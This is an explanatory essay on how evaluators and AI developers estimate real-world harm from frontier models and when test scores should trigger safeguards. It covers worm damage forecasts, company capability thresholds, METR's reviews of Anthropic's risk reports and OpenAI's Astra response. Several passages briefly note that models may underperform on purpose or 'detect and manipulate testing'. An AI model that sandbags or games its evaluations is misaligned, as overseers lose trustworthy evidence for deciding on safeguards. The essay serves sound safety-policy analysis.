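GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) starts from the ability attackers lack, rather than from a benchmark score. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine on its own. The researchers studied past cases such as WannaCry and NotPetya and concluded that the main bottleneck is developing "elite exploits". These attack widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without anyone clicking on anything.

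They then asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI made this ability widely available. The group's median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

This approach shows developers which ability to test for, and the estimate remains meaningful when models reach the top of a benchmark. However, measuring how close a model is to having that ability requires a separate test.

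Any estimate of an increase also needs a starting figure. Without one, nobody could tell whether AI had raised the total cost of cybercrime by 10%. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* aims to provide that starting figure.

### Are the numbers too precise?

A dollar figure looks more reliable than the guesses behind it. SaferAI's formula multiplies four factors, so if each is 1.5 times its true value, the total is about five times too high. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that adding detail to a model with poor data can give "a false sense of accuracy". Insurers can check a model of flood damage against records of past floods, but there are no such records for AI-assisted catastrophes. SaferAI had not yet compared its models with real incidents when it published its summary.

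The modellers largely accept this, and Murray co-wrote the workshop paper. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they argue that specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. For example, two people can both say that AI will "significantly" help attackers while one means 10% more damage and the other means ten times as much.

SaferAI's summary makes the same case using the history of nuclear power. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the figures, and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident began with such events.

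The comparison supports mapping the steps more than it supports estimating the final number. It is also easier to list the ways a reactor can fail than the ways people might use a general-purpose AI model.

A commenter on the summary raised a different objection, that experts might give better estimates if SaferAI asked them directly for the total damage. Experts who agree about every step may still disagree about the total because they think the model leaves something out. For example, SaferAI's models don't account for the possibility that criminals will launch far more attacks if the first ones are profitable, or that companies will spend more on defence once losses rise.

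SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who estimate a total may each imagine a different attack. They cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers, but weren't sure whether that finding applies here. They agreed that leaving out such responses is probably the models' biggest drawback, and they hope to use both methods and compare the results.

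With little effort, the software evaluator can likewise ask a few programmers how long the cycle will take with the model. If their answers are far from the calculated 9.7 days, either the programmers or the evaluator probably missed something. Their answers shouldn't simply replace the calculation, though, because the developers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down.

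Jackson and colleagues recommend building several simple models with different assumptions. The models may give different estimates of an effect but still lead to the same choice of action, which is often enough for a decision. Suppose the software team can choose either the AI model or the shorter review wait, but not both. By the earlier formula, the AI model is the better choice only if more than two thirds of its attempts produce a usable change. The team doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 35% or 45%, because the shorter wait is better in both cases.

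### Predictions that could turn out wrong

An estimate is much more useful if somebody can check it later, which requires defining the outcome precisely. For example, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions) whether AI progress would triple in speed.

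The study defined this as at least as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. It measured progress in "effective compute", meaning how much more computing power the older methods would need to match a newer model. People could still dispute the measurement, because somebody has to judge when two very different models are equally good.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then forecast again, assuming AI had achieved certain test results. If AI could outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. But both groups said they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027.

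Asking for forecasts in this way can show whether a test is worth building. If no result would change anyone's estimate of the effect, the evaluator should spend the money on a different test. The pilot had so few participants that its own figures are only suggestive.

The software team's forecast that the cycle will take between 8.8 and 10.6 days would be almost impossible to refute, because that range allows for a gain, a loss or no change. The team should also predict that reviewers will accept 30% to 70% of the changes that pass the tests, and that the wait for review will grow by no more than 0.8 days. Both predictions are parts of the calculation, and the team could check them against records within weeks.

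These separate predictions also reveal errors that cancel out. Suppose the cycle takes 9.7 days, exactly as expected, but reviewers accept 90% of the passing changes and the wait for review has grown by almost a day and a half. The forecast of the total was right only by luck. From the records, the team would also learn that the model writes much better code than they had assumed and that they now need more reviewers.

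## When should a test result trigger stronger safeguards?

Many companies that develop advanced AI models have promised to strengthen their safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. The level of ability or effect that triggers this promise is called a capability threshold. Several thresholds are defined by a real-world effect, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, but much of the evidence about a new model consists of test scores. Evaluators can rarely establish from a score alone that a model has crossed such a threshold. A score can still be a good reason to add safeguards, especially if the burden they impose is small compared with the harm they might prevent.

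### How companies word their thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, for novel weapons, covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons now require. A well-funded team could use such a model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

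For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world whose best AI models date from 2023. Fixing the date matters because each new model may add only a little to the last. If five models in a row each made a weapons team 20% more likely to succeed than the model before, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would raise the team's chance of success by about 150%.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if either models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. In the policy's example, a company's methods and computing power together normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the speed means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the speed condition does not mean doubling researchers'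 productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to build working zero-day exploits (attacks that use flaws the software's makers don't yet know about), from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

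The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to cause that harm. An April 2026 update kept these levels and added "tracked" ones in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, calls the update an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's own judgement.

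The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to take an explicit step between the test and the conclusion. For each systemic risk, they must write scenarios of how the harm could come about, model them with up-to-date methods, and estimate the harm's probability and severity in numbers or words. Murray and colleagues built similar models for cyberattacks, which link test scores to damage through the steps of an attack.

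Companies rarely say in advance which test score would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

An easy test can help rule out a danger. For example, a model that can't spot the mistake in a written laboratory procedure is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through making a weapon. Passing the test doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous, because a weapon-maker also needs materials, time and practical skill. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices who had models with extensive knowledge of virology did not complete the core tasks more often than novices without them.

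A low score supports leaving safeguards as they are only if the danger depends on the tested skill, the testers got the model's best performance, and the model was trying. Developers can fail to get a model's best performance. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing before it answers, though it thought the scores were unlikely to be far too low. A model may also not be trying, and Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

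Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous in some particular way. The table shows how a result on each of three versions of a test would change that 10% chance.

| Version of the test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with good elicitation | 95% | 60% | 1.4% | 15% |
| Easy, with weak elicitation | 50% | 30% | 7.4% | 16% |
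| Easy, after models have improved | 99.9% | 99% | 1.1% | 10% |

With good elicitation, a fail is very reassuring, but a pass raises the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 15%. With weak elicitation, half of the dangerous models also fail, so a fail is much less reassuring. In the last row, a fail would still be very reassuring, but hardly any model fails. A pass there takes away the developer's argument for safety while providing little evidence of danger.

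Harder tests could restore the argument, but they are expensive. Timing three skilled people on 40 tasks of 30 hours each would cost over $1 million at $300 an hour, not counting the work of writing the tasks and fixing the faulty ones.

Building the tests also takes time. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, they will nearly quadruple while a team spends seven months on a new set of tasks. The team therefore has to write tasks well beyond what today's models can do, which makes it harder to tell whether the tasks are possible at all.

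### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

In February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely on test scores to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research. The threshold at the time was whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic still decided that the model was below the threshold, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It said that ruling out this level of ability was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

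METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that this evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

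Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or, on reflection, had become more pessimistic about the model. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but pointed out that following up on only the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five still did not answer the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting that person as a no.

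The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because the developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged it badly.

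Even a larger and better survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis, it could speed up progress enormously even while people still chose the research directions.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. The second kind of evidence is only available after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model. For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". It also suggested tracking measures such as how quickly training methods become more efficient.

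By August the question had changed from whether AI could replace a researcher to whether it had doubled the pace of progress. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic said it had not reached the doubling but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2x and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

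In its November review of that report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger is high. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding that the company appears to have crossed the threshold. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, based this on a separate METR study, which estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated about twofold.

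The measurements are too rough for a rule that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold improvement in a year, and a factor of 2 means an 81-fold improvement. But METR would not be surprised if the true factor in its study were near 1.3 or 3, which would mean about a 17-fold or 729-fold improvement. A more workable rule would depend on whether the company can show that the factor is below 2, which it couldn't do with this much uncertainty.

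The cause of the acceleration also matters, because the policy excludes progress that comes from extra staff or computing power. Tadepalli argues that computing power explains much of the acceleration, but this may not change whether the threshold is met, since the policy only requires it to be plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part.

### Would a test catch a sudden jump?

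In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. It was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

A warning line works best when ability grows steadily. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, and the developer sets its warning line at 50. If each new model gains 5 points, the warning comes about two models before the danger. If one model scores 48 and the next scores 63, the developer gets no advance warning.

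Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. A year later the company reported that it couldn't predict such margins with confidence using its methods. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but expected that it might need numerical predictions in future. Developers can reduce the problem by testing a model several times during training, but this won't help if its abilities jump after training, when users give it better tools or combine many copies of it.

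### Acting on scores early

In August 2026, OpenAI strengthened safeguards for its unreleased model Astra before it had confirmed the model's abilities. After a few days of tests, it announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further evidence had confirmed the model was at the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, it would have worked on a Critical model under weaker rules for over three weeks.

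OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitored. OpenAI also gives the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for these measures, so Astra's test results were not the only reason for them.

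Poor preparation may have caused some of the delay. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI was still defining new security requirements in the weeks after the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework. An early trigger would be less burdensome if the company had already built and tested the safeguards.

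The best argument for acting early is that measurements of a model's effects can come too late to be useful. Outside a laboratory, the clearest evidence that a model helps attackers is an attack. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued after the Hugging Face break-in that if it didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. In AI research, delay matters more as progress speeds up. If progress has doubled in speed, a company that spends six months confirming this will make as much progress in that time as it used to make in a year.

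### Waiting for measured effects

The best argument for waiting is that scores no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Once nearly every new model passes a test, a policy of adding safeguards after a pass applies to all of them, and staff may learn to treat a pass as a formality. Stricter safeguards also keep useful models from people who need them. OpenAI wants models like Astra to help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and delaying access postpones that help.

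Competition adds to the drawbacks of pausing. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company pauses and others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone.

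Measured effects can also show which safeguards would help. If beginners using a model fail at the hands-on steps, blocking detailed troubleshooting advice may prevent more harm than blocking textbook facts. But a study may not give a clear answer in time, or at all. The novice biology trial, for example, was too small to rule out a worrying effect.

### Matching the safeguard to the evidence

The choice between the two policies depends on what the safeguards cost. If they would work, a company should add them when

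chance that the model is dangerous > cost of the safeguards / harm they would prevent

If the safeguards cost $30 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model, the company should add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 3%. In the earlier example, a model that passes the easy test has a 15% chance of being dangerous, so the company should add the safeguards even though the model is probably harmless. It should also add them before running the test, when the chance is 10%. Only a fail, which lowers the chance to 1.4%, would justify leaving them out.

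If the safeguards cost $300 million instead, the company should act only if the probability is above 30%. A pass on the test isn't enough, so the company needs evidence closer to the real effect. A danger such as an engineered pandemic could cause so much harm that even very expensive safeguards can be worthwhile at a low probability. In any real case the starting figure of 10% is a guess, so a company should check whether its decision would change if the figure were 2% or 30%.

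So neither policy is right for every safeguard. Monitoring, tighter access and stronger security should start as soon as tests can no longer rule the danger out, because a company can relax them if later evidence is reassuring. A long halt in training needs better evidence, but the company should set a date for getting it and keep the other safeguards in place until then. OpenAI roughly followed this order with Astra. Google DeepMind says it already applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025), and Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to set earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require less demanding safeguards.

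A shared trigger would weaken the objection about competition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30) proposes common safety standards for developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that one measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is an even less direct measure of real-world effect than an exam score, but it can keep improving after a model has answered every exam question correctly, so it could indicate when a model needs closer scrutiny. The proposal does not specify the first cutoff or what a developer would have to show before continuing. Until someone sets the cutoff, each company will still decide for itself when its model needs that scrutiny.
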